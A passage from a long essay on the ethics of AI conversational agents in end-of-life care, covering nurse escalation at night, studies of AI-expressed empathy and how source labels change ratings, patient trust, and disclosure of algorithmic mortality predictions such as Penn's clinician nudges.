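- 8:30. A member of the day staff asks how she is and whether she wants to finish the conversation. Her record says that it stopped because she was upset, and marks her answers as incomplete.

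If she had said at 3:01 that she wanted nobody, the program should have respected that and told her she could change her mind. It should still have called someone if she said she might harm herself, could not breathe or was in severe pain, and it should have told her so before they began. Many dying people say they are ready to go when they have no thought of suicide. A program will have trouble telling the difference, so a person has to judge, even if that means some unnecessary calls.

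The case turns on whether anyone picks up. If each of two ward nurses is busy half the time, and their work is unrelated, neither is free for a quarter of the night:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The real share is probably higher because one emergency often occupies both. Adding a remote nurse who is busy a fifth of the time reduces the figure to 5% (0.25 × 0.2), and one remote nurse could cover several hospitals. Ouchi and colleagues' nurses already held their conversations by video, so this is plausible.

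Some older systems also kept people involved. *A protocol driven bedside digital conversational agent to support nurse teams* describes an animated animal on a tablet for older hospital patients. Live health advocates monitored and controlled it, so patients did not have to wait for a handover. *Health Chatbots in Africa* covers Zuri, a Kenyan chatbot that could pass conversations to live counsellors. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients prefer healthcare providers' AI agents to public chatbots* reports a survey by the software company Salesforce in which 89% of patients called an "escalate to human" option essential for trusting AI with administrative support. But an escalation button with nobody to respond may be worse than no button, because the patient asks for help and finds that none comes.

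A hospital that cannot arrange staff cover at night should switch off the questions about dying during those hours. The tablet could still play music, phone a relative or call for help. The patient might have wept alone anyway, but the program raised the subject, so the hospital owes her someone to talk to. It would be different if she had already been lying awake with these thoughts, because a program that offered to call someone could then only have improved her night.

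### When people feel safer with a machine

Some patients would rather talk to an AI than a nurse, perhaps because they are ashamed of having smoked, or because they want to stop treatment while their family urges them to continue. The Washington Times (2017) quoted Rosemary Lloyd of The Conversation Project, a charity that encourages people to talk about end-of-life care. She said it was hard for humans to be non-judgmental in these conversations, so some people might find a chatbot easier.

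The best numbers come from Livi, a chatbot on the patient website of the Colorado health system UCHealth. Dellavalle, Ellis, Moore and colleagues surveyed 617 of its users and interviewed 46. Some preferred it for sensitive subjects such as mental health or gender-affirming care because it felt more private and less embarrassing. About 25% worried about being judged on their conversations with the chatbot, compared with 36% for those with a doctor. That gap is large enough to take seriously, even though only 20% of the people approached took part and all of them already used the chatbot.

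It is less clear that people felt safer *because* Livi was a machine. Matthew DeCamp, the study's senior author, said in *How Are Patients Using Healthcare Chatbots?* (Hastings, 2025) that only one in three identified it as fully automated. The others may have felt at ease with Livi because they thought a person was behind it. Older users were more willing to share than younger ones because they associated Livi with their health system and expected the usual medical confidentiality, so part of their comfort came from the hospital's reputation.

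The Livi evidence is also dated, as the interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2024. Most people used the chatbot for tasks such as booking appointments and wanted a human for diagnosis. DeCamp thinks a chatbot like this may meet a real need for now, but warns that clinicians could lose the skill of having awkward conversations if they hand them over to it. He would rather clinicians learned to have those conversations without judging.

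TechTarget, however, describes an experiment in *MIS Quarterly* in which everyone saw identical messages from a therapist. People who believed the messages came from a chatbot found them much more judgmental. One possible explanation is that people confide more easily in a machine but dislike it when the machine comments on their feelings. If so, patients may readily tell a program what they value but dislike its replies when they are upset. In *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, conducted in South Africa, one participant was glad that nobody would judge them for seeking help, while another found the replies robotic and hard to relate to.

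Bickmore's agent comes closest to the subject here. It was a cartoon character on a tablet, and patients chose their replies from a list. Its modules covered symptoms, exercise, meditation, spiritual needs, advance care planning and storytelling. Smithsonian Magazine reported that it offered end-of-life planning and let family or caregivers know when a patient was ready to discuss it. If a patient reported a problem that might need medical help, it notified a nurse.

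Utami, Bickmore and colleagues (2017), in *Talk About Death*, asked older adults to discuss end-of-life subjects with a virtual agent. All of them were comfortable doing so. Their momentary anxiety and their anxiety about death both fell, and more of them intended to make a will. However, the participants were not necessarily dying, and one calm conversation is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

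A randomised trial at Boston Medical Center should have filled that gap. According to the registration that Syfrah (2016) reproduces, it ran from August 2017 to October 2022 and had 367 participants whose clinicians would not have been surprised if they died within a year. One group took the tablet home and used it daily, while the other had usual care. The researchers planned to measure quality of life every month for up to six months, and mental health at the end. AI Analytics' *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*, a summary of the grant, also lists social isolation, depression and anxiety among the outcomes.

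Four years later, the team does not appear to have published the main results. Without them, the trial is not evidence that the agent failed or that it makes dying people safer or less lonely. The trial also excluded people who were suicidal and those already under the palliative care team, so even good results would not have covered some of the patients who most need protection.

### Harm that appears days later

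Rahman and colleagues asked patients to rate ED GOAL-AI straight after the conversation. Ratings taken then can show whether the questions were clear, but they miss any emotional harm that develops later. A patient may be cheerful during a five-minute conversation, then lie awake days later thinking about what "if time becomes short" meant. She may regret what she said about her son when he reads it in the record.

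Early ratings can exaggerate harm as well as understate it. Someone who is still crying may give a low score and be grateful a week later that the subject is finally in the open.

People can also like a program without benefiting from it. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* randomised 76 people in London who were waiting for talking therapy, and gave some of them Wysa, a mental health chatbot. Those given Wysa appreciated it as an accessible source of support, but depression scores changed by about 2.6 points in both groups over 12 weeks. The trial was too small to show that Wysa has no effect, and 30 of the 76 people lost contact before the end.

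Dropout like that would matter even more in serious illness, because the patients who cannot answer a later survey are often those who have become sicker or died. If 100 patients talk to a program, 60 reply to a survey a month later, and three of them say the conversation still distresses them, that is 5% of those who replied. The true number among all 100 could be anywhere from three, if none of the 40 who didn't reply were distressed, to 43, if all of them were. Nurses and relatives could provide some of the missing information.

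Hospital incident reports may not help much, since they depend on staff noticing a problem and thinking it worth reporting. Staff are much more likely to report a fall than a sleepless night. A better study would contact patients the next day, after a week and after a month. It would ask whether they had slept, whether they wished the conversation had not happened, and whether anyone had come when they needed someone. It would also need a comparison group, because seriously ill people have bad nights even when no AI is involved.

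## Whether a machine may express sympathy

When patients began to cry, ED GOAL-AI replied with phrases like "I completely understand". Its designers could easily delete that phrase, but the program would still need something to say, because reading the next question to someone in tears is worse. They have to decide which expressions of sympathy a program can honestly use, and the answer depends on which part of empathy they mean.

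### Three things called empathy

A man with heart failure might ask his doctor three times what the hospital car park costs. A perceptive doctor may realise he is worried about his wife, who drives in every day and will soon have to manage alone. Understanding what someone feels in this way is often called cognitive empathy. The doctor may also be moved by his worry, and may say something that shows it, such as "You're thinking about how she'll cope."

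*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes two parts of being moved by another person. Emotional empathy is sharing the other person's feeling while knowing that it is theirs. Motivational empathy is caring about their welfare and being ready to act on it. A palliative doctor who sees several dying people a day can't grieve with each of them, and most of them wouldn't want her to, but they expect her to care what happens to them.

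Recognizing a person's emotion, being moved by it and expressing sympathy can each occur without the others. A fraudster may recognize a widow's loneliness and speak to her tenderly while caring only about her savings. A shy nurse may be deeply moved and say nothing. Patients can observe only a clinician's words, tone and later actions, so researchers usually measure expressed empathy, meaning words or tone that convey understanding and concern, whether or not the speaker feels anything.

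Language models are good at expressing empathy, and the same paper predicts that AI will match or surpass people at recognising emotions. It also argues that current systems don't share joy or sorrow, so a reply that seems to share an experience is untruthful, however well worded. Some philosophers are less sure that AI systems feel nothing. But no existing test can settle the question, so a hospital can't promise a patient that its software feels sorry for her.

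### What clinicians learn to say

Palliative clinicians treat expressing empathy as a skill people can learn. *Giving language to empathy* (KevinMD, 2022) is a first-person account of choosing to train with palliative doctors and learning that "words matter". Many clinicians learn five kinds of reply under the mnemonic NURSE: naming the emotion, showing understanding, expressing respect, offering support and exploring further. The table applies them to the woman with lung cancer who says she will not see her granddaughter start school.

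| | What a clinician might say | Could a program say it truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "It sounds as if that makes you very sad." | Yes, as a guess that she can correct |
| Understand | "I can only imagine how hard that is." | Doubtful, because it implies a speaker who can imagine her situation |
| Respect | "You've kept looking after her all through your treatment." | Yes, if she has told it so |
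| Support | "We'll be here for you, whatever happens." | Only if staff know about her and will come |
| Explore | "Tell me more about her." | It makes no claim, though she may assume that somebody wants to know |

Clinicians prefer "I can only imagine" to "I completely understand" because it admits the limits of what they know. A healthy doctor does not know what it is like to be dying, and even one who has had cancer has not had this patient's cancer or family. "I completely understand" also tends to end the subject, since the patient has no reason to explain what the doctor already understands. "I can only imagine" acknowledges that the patient knows her own experience best, and she may go on to say more.

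"I completely understand" is false when a program uses it, as it is when almost anyone does. "I understand" can be harmless when it introduces what the program has taken in, as in "I understand that you want to be at home", because the patient can correct it. "I can only imagine" is more troublesome. A nurse who says it draws on her own losses and fear of death. A language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of grief and can write another, but it is unclear whether that counts as imagining anything, and few patients would understand the phrase in such a limited sense. So a phrase that is modest from a nurse may be an overstatement from a program. "That is a very hard thing to face" would express the same sympathy without describing the speaker.

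### The deception argument

Members of the public have raised the same worry. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted to "protect and not mislead vulnerable patients" who encounter bots that simulate empathy, while allowing that such bots might help when no relative or member of staff is available. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Sympathetic words imply that the speaker has a feeling, or has shared the experience.
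2. An AI system has no such feeling or experience, or none that anyone can vouch for.
3. A dying person may rely on the implication, for example by confiding more than she otherwise would or by believing that somebody is concerned about her.
4. Therefore the words mislead her, even if nobody meant them to.

The first premise should be that sympathetic words imply concern, which is more a matter of motivation than of feeling at that moment. A junior doctor at the end of a night shift may tell a family "I wish things were different" because a course taught her to say it, when she mostly feels tired. Few people would call her a liar. The family take her to mean that she cares how things go for them, and she does, since she will chase the pharmacy for the morphine and come back before she goes home.

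This also shows why following a formula is a weak objection to AI sympathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 replies written by six models with 1,290 written by people. The models kept to a well-liked template that included validating a feeling and paraphrasing what the person had said. NURSE is also a template, and a tired doctor can use it honestly because she is prepared to act on what it implies.

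Words of sympathy can be sincere even if their author felt nothing, provided somebody adopts them. The writer of a sympathy card's verse never met the person who died, yet the card deceives nobody, because a friend chose it, signed it and meant it. A clinician who reads an AI draft, corrects it and sends it under her own name does much the same, but one who sends it unread has not adopted its words. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026), a study of imagined cases at one Japanese centre, found higher ratings for written explanations of end-of-life care in the intensive care unit when physicians revised AI drafts.

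When a program expresses sympathy directly to a patient, no particular person is offering it. The hospital could have the program say that the ward team is sorry the patient is going through this, and that may be true. But the message would be about as impersonal as a condolence letter from a company, and patients are likely to place little value on it.

The third premise looks weakest for a patient who knows that she is talking to an AI. Passengers don't think a railway loudspeaker regrets the delay it apologises for, and "I'm sorry to hear that" from a tablet could work as the same kind of convention. But people don't always keep in mind that they are talking to a machine. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* examined what users wrote to the mental health chatbot and found 212 who thanked it and 87 who addressed it as if it were a person.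 Only three of these mentioned that it lacked human qualities. One user wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems." Another told Wysa that it had no feelings but still took trouble over people.

The second of these users did not believe that Wysa had feelings but still credited it with making an effort for other people. That belief matters more at the end of life, because a patient who thinks the program is concerned about her may also expect it to tell the nurse about her pain. Illness also makes it harder to keep in mind that the voice is a program, and someone who understood this on Monday may be confused by fever and more morphine by Thursday.

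The argument therefore holds for a program that claims feelings, shared experience or lasting concern, as in "I feel your pain" or "I'll be thinking of you". It does not hold for words that a clinician has really adopted, or for replies that acknowledge what the patient said without describing the speaker. "I'm sorry" is a borderline case. Most people will hear it as a convention, but a designer who has an equally kind alternative gains little by risking it.

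A woman with two days to live may be better off with a comforting illusion of sympathy than with scrupulous wording. If she has said that she would like the program to talk to her as a friend would, it is hard to see who is wronged. Without her agreement, the hospital would be choosing the illusion for her, at a time when she is unlikely to find out.

### Whether the obstacle is one of principle

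The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern go further than the deception argument. In a 2021 paper they claim that AI cannot supply the empathy that health care needs, even with better engineering. According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they argue that simulating empathy with AI is impossible because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human being.

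*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes a kind of empathy that requires patients to perceive that the person caring for them attends to, understands and respects their experience, and wants to help because their well-being matters in itself. Software can create this perception, but on this account the perception would be mistaken. *Why care resists coding* draws on Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather's paper to argue that simulated feeling may reproduce the appearance of empathy without its moral basis.

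One reply to critics of machine empathy is that their standard is too strict. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an AI system could plausibly meet that definition. The paper is right about the definitions, but they support the reply less than they seem to. Medical schools defined empathy as a skill because that was the part they could teach and examine. They could assume that their students were people with a duty to the patient, so the definition did not need to mention it.

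Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) argue in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that the limits of today's systems are a poor guide to what artificial empathy could become. They were responding to the psychologist Anat Perry's 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, and they object to the word "never". That is a fair objection to a claim about all possible machines, but it doesn't help a hospital that is choosing software this year.

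The most serious reply, from Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) in *In praise of empathic AI*, changes the question. They write only of "expressions of empathy" and ask when these help or harm the person who receives them. Seen this way, AI has advantages, because it does not tire of sad stories or avoid them, and it is available to people who have nobody else. The Stanford doctor Jonathan Chen came to a similar view after asking a chatbot to play a clinician while he played a relative deciding about a feeding tube for someone with advancing dementia. He concluded that humans "do not have a monopoly on empathy, counseling, and communication" (Handler, 2024, *Can AI Deliver Compassion?*). The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* accepts that AI often outscores doctors on empathy, but blames health systems that leave doctors too little time to behave like human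 beings, and would rather repair those systems than replace the doctors.

The two sides disagree about whether empathy helps patients because they feel cared for or because they actually are. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* suggests that the answer depends on the task. Someone using an AI care assistant may need only competent help, whereas in psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, feeling truly cared for is widely considered essential. A serious illness conversation includes both kinds of task. Asking a patient who should decide for her if she cannot is almost administrative, while staying with her after she has heard that time may be short is closer to psychotherapy.

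The moral half of Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather's case is the stronger half. If patients in distress deserve human empathy, the hospital owes it to them, and a message on a tablet can't take its place. But a program that says "That is a very hard thing to face" while a nurse is on the way doesn't deprive the patient of that empathy. The hospital would wrong the patient if it sent the message instead of the nurse.

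### How people rate the words, and how the label changes it

In a study of people with cancer, 72.4% preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians, according to *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 notice from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, an American organisation. The analysis used data from a trial called PALL-AI. This is probably the study listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship*, which enrolled 202 patients with cancer at the Mayo Clinic's palliative care clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, between April and June 2025.

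According to the registration that Syfrah reproduces, each patient read two brief statements about their illness, one by an AI system and one by a palliative physician who had the same writing instructions. Half of the surveys labelled the source of each statement, so if this is the right trial, about half of the raters knew which was which. The researchers expected the labels to make patients favour the physician. A single figure of 72.4% can't show whether that happened. A hospital would need to know, because patients ought to be told when a program wrote the words.

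With about 200 patients, chance alone could move the figure by roughly six points either way. The bigger weakness is that patients compared only one pair of texts. A different physician might have written a better statement, and testing more patients would not correct for that. CAPC also reports that positive language may explain the preference. This calls for caution, because people in a clinic may well enjoy reading the more hopeful of two paragraphs, but someone who has just heard bad news may need a reply that focuses on that news.

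A larger experiment separates the effect of the words from the effect of the label. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, along with a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply to each. They asked 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient and rate one reply. Some people learned the true author and others were given the wrong one. Average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

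| | Told that a chatbot wrote it | Told that a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physicians' replies | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's wording raised ratings by about one point, and believing that a physician had written the reply raised them by about 0.3. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58. The label effect is also less certain, because only a third of the final sample had been told that a chatbot wrote the reply, and the sample included only people who correctly named the supposed author. If the groups started out equal in size, the chatbot groups lost many more people.

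The physicians were volunteers answering strangers' questions, and trained coders judged their replies far more hurried than ChatGPT's. Even so, the physicians' replies weren't always colder. One question came from a frightened 28-year-old who had read that people with his suspected heart defect die at 35. ChatGPT told him that it was "understandable that you are feeling anxious" and suggested a mental health professional. The physician wrote, "YOU are not a statistic," and explained why the figure probably did not apply to him.

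*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as written by a human or by AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed that a human was the author. The effect persisted with longer replies, delays and different models, and came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care.

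That last detail supports the third premise of the deception argument. If readers had taken "I feel for you" as a mere convention, it should not have mattered much who wrote it. But they valued it less when they learned that a machine had written it, so at least some of them had been relying on what it implied.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), gave people replies to a difficult situation in their own lives, some written by AI and some by other people. Here too, the AI replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label reduced the effect. According to the account of this study in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and humans when both were accurately labelled. Ruben and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI kept its lead under truthful labels.

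How much higher people rate AI replies than human ones may depend on who wrote the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events, such as a father's sudden death, and chose each time whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI. In two of the experiments, five undergraduates wrote the human replies, and people rated the AI replies more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. In another, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and people whose replies had earned high ratings, and the AI lead shrank to about 0.2 points. No study of this kind has yet compared AI with experienced palliative clinicians speaking to their own patients, and these results suggest that the lead might disappear in such a comparison.

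Wenger and colleagues also found that people chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, though they liked the AI replies better when they got them. The preference is consistent but mild, and a minority mostly chose AI. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Someone who is dying may not have weeks, so this preference could leave them with no reply unless the hospital provides a person quickly.

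*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a more awkward result for clinicians who use AI to draft their messages. Its 1,050 participants rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. Both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human, a small difference. Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) describes a survey of patient volunteers at Duke University, who found AI drafts more caring and were only slightly less satisfied when they learned about the AI.

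Suspicion can spread to clinicians who use no AI. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. Perry, who worked on those studies, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". A bereaved husband may assume that software wrote a letter a doctor spent ten minutes on.

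Results also vary by field. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025) compared a clinician's text with one by GPT-5 in emergency eye care, without telling patients which was which, and the human text scored higher on empathy. Dermatologists also beat AI in two studies covered by *Artificial intelligence shows more empathy towards patients than doctors do*, a press summary of a research review. Every study in that review used written text, including one that produced audio but had people rate the transcript. This is a serious gap, because much of what a clinician conveys to a dying person is not in the words.

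### Silence and presence

Burry, Nakagawa and Blinderman (2024), in *You Are Not Alone*, examine the appeal of chatbots for clinicians who are not palliative specialists. As Pinto and colleagues summarise the article, AI can suggest phrases and give a difficult conversation a logical structure, which may make an inexperienced clinician more confident. But it does not convey silence or non-verbal communication, or understand the emotional exchange between the people in the room. Burry and colleagues conclude that AI cannot currently replace communication skills.

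The Serious Illness Conversation Guide includes a silent pause after the prognosis. Researchers use the term "connectional silence" for pauses that draw people in a conversation together. Such silences are associated with better quality of life and with treatment decisions that match what patients want. A project described by Pinto and colleagues recorded palliative care consultations with hospital patients who had advanced cancer, and its software identified these silences well from the sound and the words.

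Software can detect a silence much more easily than it can share one. When a doctor sits quietly beside a patient, the patient knows that the doctor could be elsewhere and has chosen to stay. A tablet makes no such choice, and a patient can't easily tell whether it is waiting for her, still processing her last sentence or broken. Designers should still build in pauses to give her time to cry or think, but a machine's pause isn't company. For the same reason, if a program says "you are not alone" to a woman by herself in a side room at night, the statement is true only if somebody is on the way.

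Software may help most before the clinician speaks with the patient or family. The bioethicist John Lantos describes an experiment in which people who received AI feedback on their replies to online posts expressed more empathy than those who wrote alone, and Chen hopes that rehearsing with chatbots will make doctors better with patients. A junior doctor could practise telling a simulated daughter that her father will not leave intensive care, and try different ways of answering her anger. The doctor would still need to learn to stay silent. Rizvi argues in *Artificial Empathy* that future physicians must practise sitting with grief without trying to resolve it at once, and a chatbot that always has a reply ready is poorly suited to that exercise.

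## Trust, and what patients should be told

A patient has no reason to mind that her doctor rehearsed with a chatbot. She might mind a good deal if nobody had told her that software had flagged her as likely to die soon, drafted the doctor's kind letter or recorded what she said about her son. Whether she would be right to mind depends on what she trusted the doctor to do.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

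Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any good will towards them. People who trust someone depend on that person's good will and accept the possibility of being harmed, which is why they can feel betrayed.

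Baier also asks what one person entrusts to another. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy, even if he means well, because the parents did not leave the nursery walls in his care. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend usually trusts the friend to listen and keep them private, not to step in and fix them. In the same way, a seriously ill woman who tells her doctor what she fears entrusts him with those words for the sake of her own care.

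A patient may trust a person or institution that is not trustworthy, such as a hospital that sells what she says, or distrust one that is, such as a nurse who would never repeat it. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, call trust in an AI system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Much of the literature is less precise. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* reviewed 33 papers and found that 19 discussed trust without explicitly defining it. Several papers described trust as valuable because people will not adopt AI without it. A hospital that values trust for this reason has a motive to keep patients comfortable, and the easiest way to do that is to tell them very little.

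Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both people becoming aware of it. If we extend this idea a little, we can roughly test a doctor's secrecy by considering whether his patient would still trust him if she knew what he was doing. The test is only rough because a frightened patient may stop trusting a doctor who has done nothing wrong.

### Whether a patient can trust an AI

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday without trusting them. A man in chronic pain also makes a prediction when he goes back to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she will help, but he trusts her as well. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley surveys, the doctor either cares about the patient's interests or has an obligation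 to do what he trusts her to do. An AI system has no motives, and nobody could sensibly blame it for a missed diagnosis.

Hatherley also fears that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will end up depending on something they cannot trust. In serious illness conversations, this could happen with prognosis. It is much less likely with the patient's values, which she knows better than any system does.

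Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that none of this matters much. He compares criticising an AI system for not being trustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back, and argues that patients mostly need the system to be accurate and consistent. That is reasonable for software that reads scans, but less so for a program that asks about dying, because the patient also depends on someone to act on her answers and keep them private.

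Others defend the idea of trusting AI. Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2021) argue in *Intentional machines* that medical AI systems carry human intentions, and propose judging them by reliability, competence and intentions. According to Hanhart and Zohar's (2026) summary in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Ferrario and colleagues define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the checks on what makes it reliable. Patients are in that position from the start because they cannot check the algorithm themselves, so someone has to check it for them.

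Hanhart and Zohar would reserve the word "trust" for those who can answer for what they do. A doctor who doubts a radiologist's report can question the radiologist, argue, and hold the radiologist responsible, but she can't do any of this with an algorithm. An algorithm's errors may also affect a whole group of patients at once.

Both sides of this debate trace a patient's trust back to people. If a program's intentions come from its makers, a patient who trusts the program is trusting them. If she cannot trust a program, she can only trust the clinician and the hospital that put it at her bedside. This fits Mainz's claim that trust creates no duties by itself. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion that would save him and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that a transfusion was possible. Mainz doubts that this trust obliges the doctor to stay silent. Many clinicians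 would still say he must, though their reason would be the confidentiality he owes every patient. Similarly, a patient's mistaken belief that a chatbot is devoted to her gives the chatbot no duties, but the hospital already had duties to her before she used it.

De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, argue that people can feel betrayed by a hospital itself and should be able to hold it to account. They start from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting people means relying on them to meet a commitment, including one that comes with their role. They add that patients may have good reason to distrust a hospital and still have to rely on it. One of their examples is an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care, which referred Black patients considerably less often than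 white patients. Attendance is therefore poor evidence of trust, since a seriously ill person may keep coming back because they have nowhere else to go.

Patients seem to extend their trust in clinicians to AI. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports that good experiences with health professionals were a precondition for trusting the software. But hospitals cannot assume patients have that trust. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* cites a survey in which American adults had little trust in health systems to use AI responsibly, and some groups had less than others. If patients trust an AI system because they trust their doctor, a failure of the system can also damage their trust in the doctor.

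### When an algorithm prompts the conversation

In 2019 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a system that prompted doctors to hold serious illness conversations. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) report the trial in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. It worked like this:

1. Every Thursday an algorithm used health records to estimate the risk that each cancer patient due in clinic the following week would die within 180 days.
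2. Each clinician received an email about how many of these conversations they had held in the past four weeks, with a comparison to colleagues.
3. The email linked to a list of up to six of the clinician's patients with the highest risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. It described them as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation.
4. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician received a reminder by text message, unless they had opted out or had held the conversation in the past two months.

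All the clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system in random order. Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients under usual care and at 15.2% under the new system. The trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the emails and reminders, and Manz and colleagues think the automatic reminders may have mattered most. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, which covered 20,506 patients, reports that the rate rose from 3.4% to 13.5% and that the share of patients who had chemotherapy or similar drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. According to Freethink's *AI helps terminal cancer patients make the most of their final days*, Penn then extended the algorithm to all its cancer practices.

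The university's ethics board waived patients' consent to the 2019 trial, on the grounds that the trial evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk. In 2020 STAT, an American health news site, found that hospitals often used AI tools, including some that predict death, without telling patients. Doctors said that discussing the tools would take time from more useful matters, and that the software was only one of many things they considered. Karyn Baum, a doctor in Minnesota whose hospitals used AI to plan discharges, compared it to an X-ray, saying she would not describe an X-ray as having "decided" that someone could go home, though patients know when they have had an X-ray. Parkland Hospital in Dallas asked patients to agree to the use of a tool that predicted death within 48 hours.

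STAT asked four people who had been seriously ill whether they would have wanted to know that AI was used in their care. Three would not. One of them, Katy Grainger, who had survived sepsis, said of doctors, "I just trust that they're doing it well." The fourth, a kidney patient called Paul Conway, insisted on being told. Four people are too few to settle the matter. The lack of complaints does not settle it either, because people rarely complain about something they do not know has happened. STAT found nobody who had learned afterwards of an undisclosed AI system in their care, and *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that researchers looking for ethics consultations about AI found none on record.

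A patient probably wouldn't have good reason to feel betrayed by the calculation itself, since doctors routinely estimate how long people will live without telling them. But an evasive answer could betray her trust. If she asks why the doctor has brought up dying today, and he says he raises it with everyone when a text message prompted him, he has lied to her at the start of a conversation that depends on honesty.

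A patient might also care why the hospital built the system. Ravi Parikh, one of the Penn researchers, says in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* that the work came largely from an operational priority of the health system, which, like others, tended to overuse resources near the end of life. The fall in late chemotherapy may be what well-informed patients would choose, but it also saves money. Mixed motives are compatible with trust. In Baier's example, customers can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep the food safe, and also trust him not to want them harmed. Problems arise when the two motives conflict. A hospital should be able to tell the patient truthfully that no prediction will be used to withhold treatment she wants and could benefit from.

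Patients who never had the conversation may have the strongest complaint. Clinicians recorded no conversation at about 85% of the high-risk visits under Penn's new system, though some of these patients may have talked with their doctor later or without a note. If a widower learned that the hospital had listed his wife as high risk, reminded her doctor and still let her die without the conversation, he could fairly ask what the list was for. Patients whom an algorithm wrongly fails to flag may also not be offered a conversation, and they are even less likely to find out.

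Telling a patient about her own prediction has drawbacks. "The computer picked you out" is itself a prognosis, which she may not want and could easily misread. The median predicted risk of death within six months at high-risk visits in the Penn trial was about 35%, so a typical patient on the list was more likely than not to be alive six months later. *An experiment in end-of-life care* (Robbins, 2020) reports that Stanford did not show even its clinicians the predicted odds of death. Ron Li, one of the system's leaders, said the team did not think the figure was accurate enough or that clinicians could interpret it properly, although the model drew on more than 13,000 pieces of information from each patient's record, according to WBUR's *Smarter health the ethics of AI death predictor* (2022). Clinicians quoted in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem* worried that patients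 would come across a machine's prognosis in their records with nobody there to explain it.

Telling patients about the practice avoids most of these problems. A clinic can tell all its patients that software helps staff decide when to offer a conversation about future care, and that anyone can ask for one. This reveals nothing about any individual. If a patient then asks whether the software picked her out, the doctor can say that it reminded him and, if he agrees, that he also thinks it is a good time to talk. If she asks what it predicted, he can first find out how much she wants to know, as he would with any other question about prognosis.

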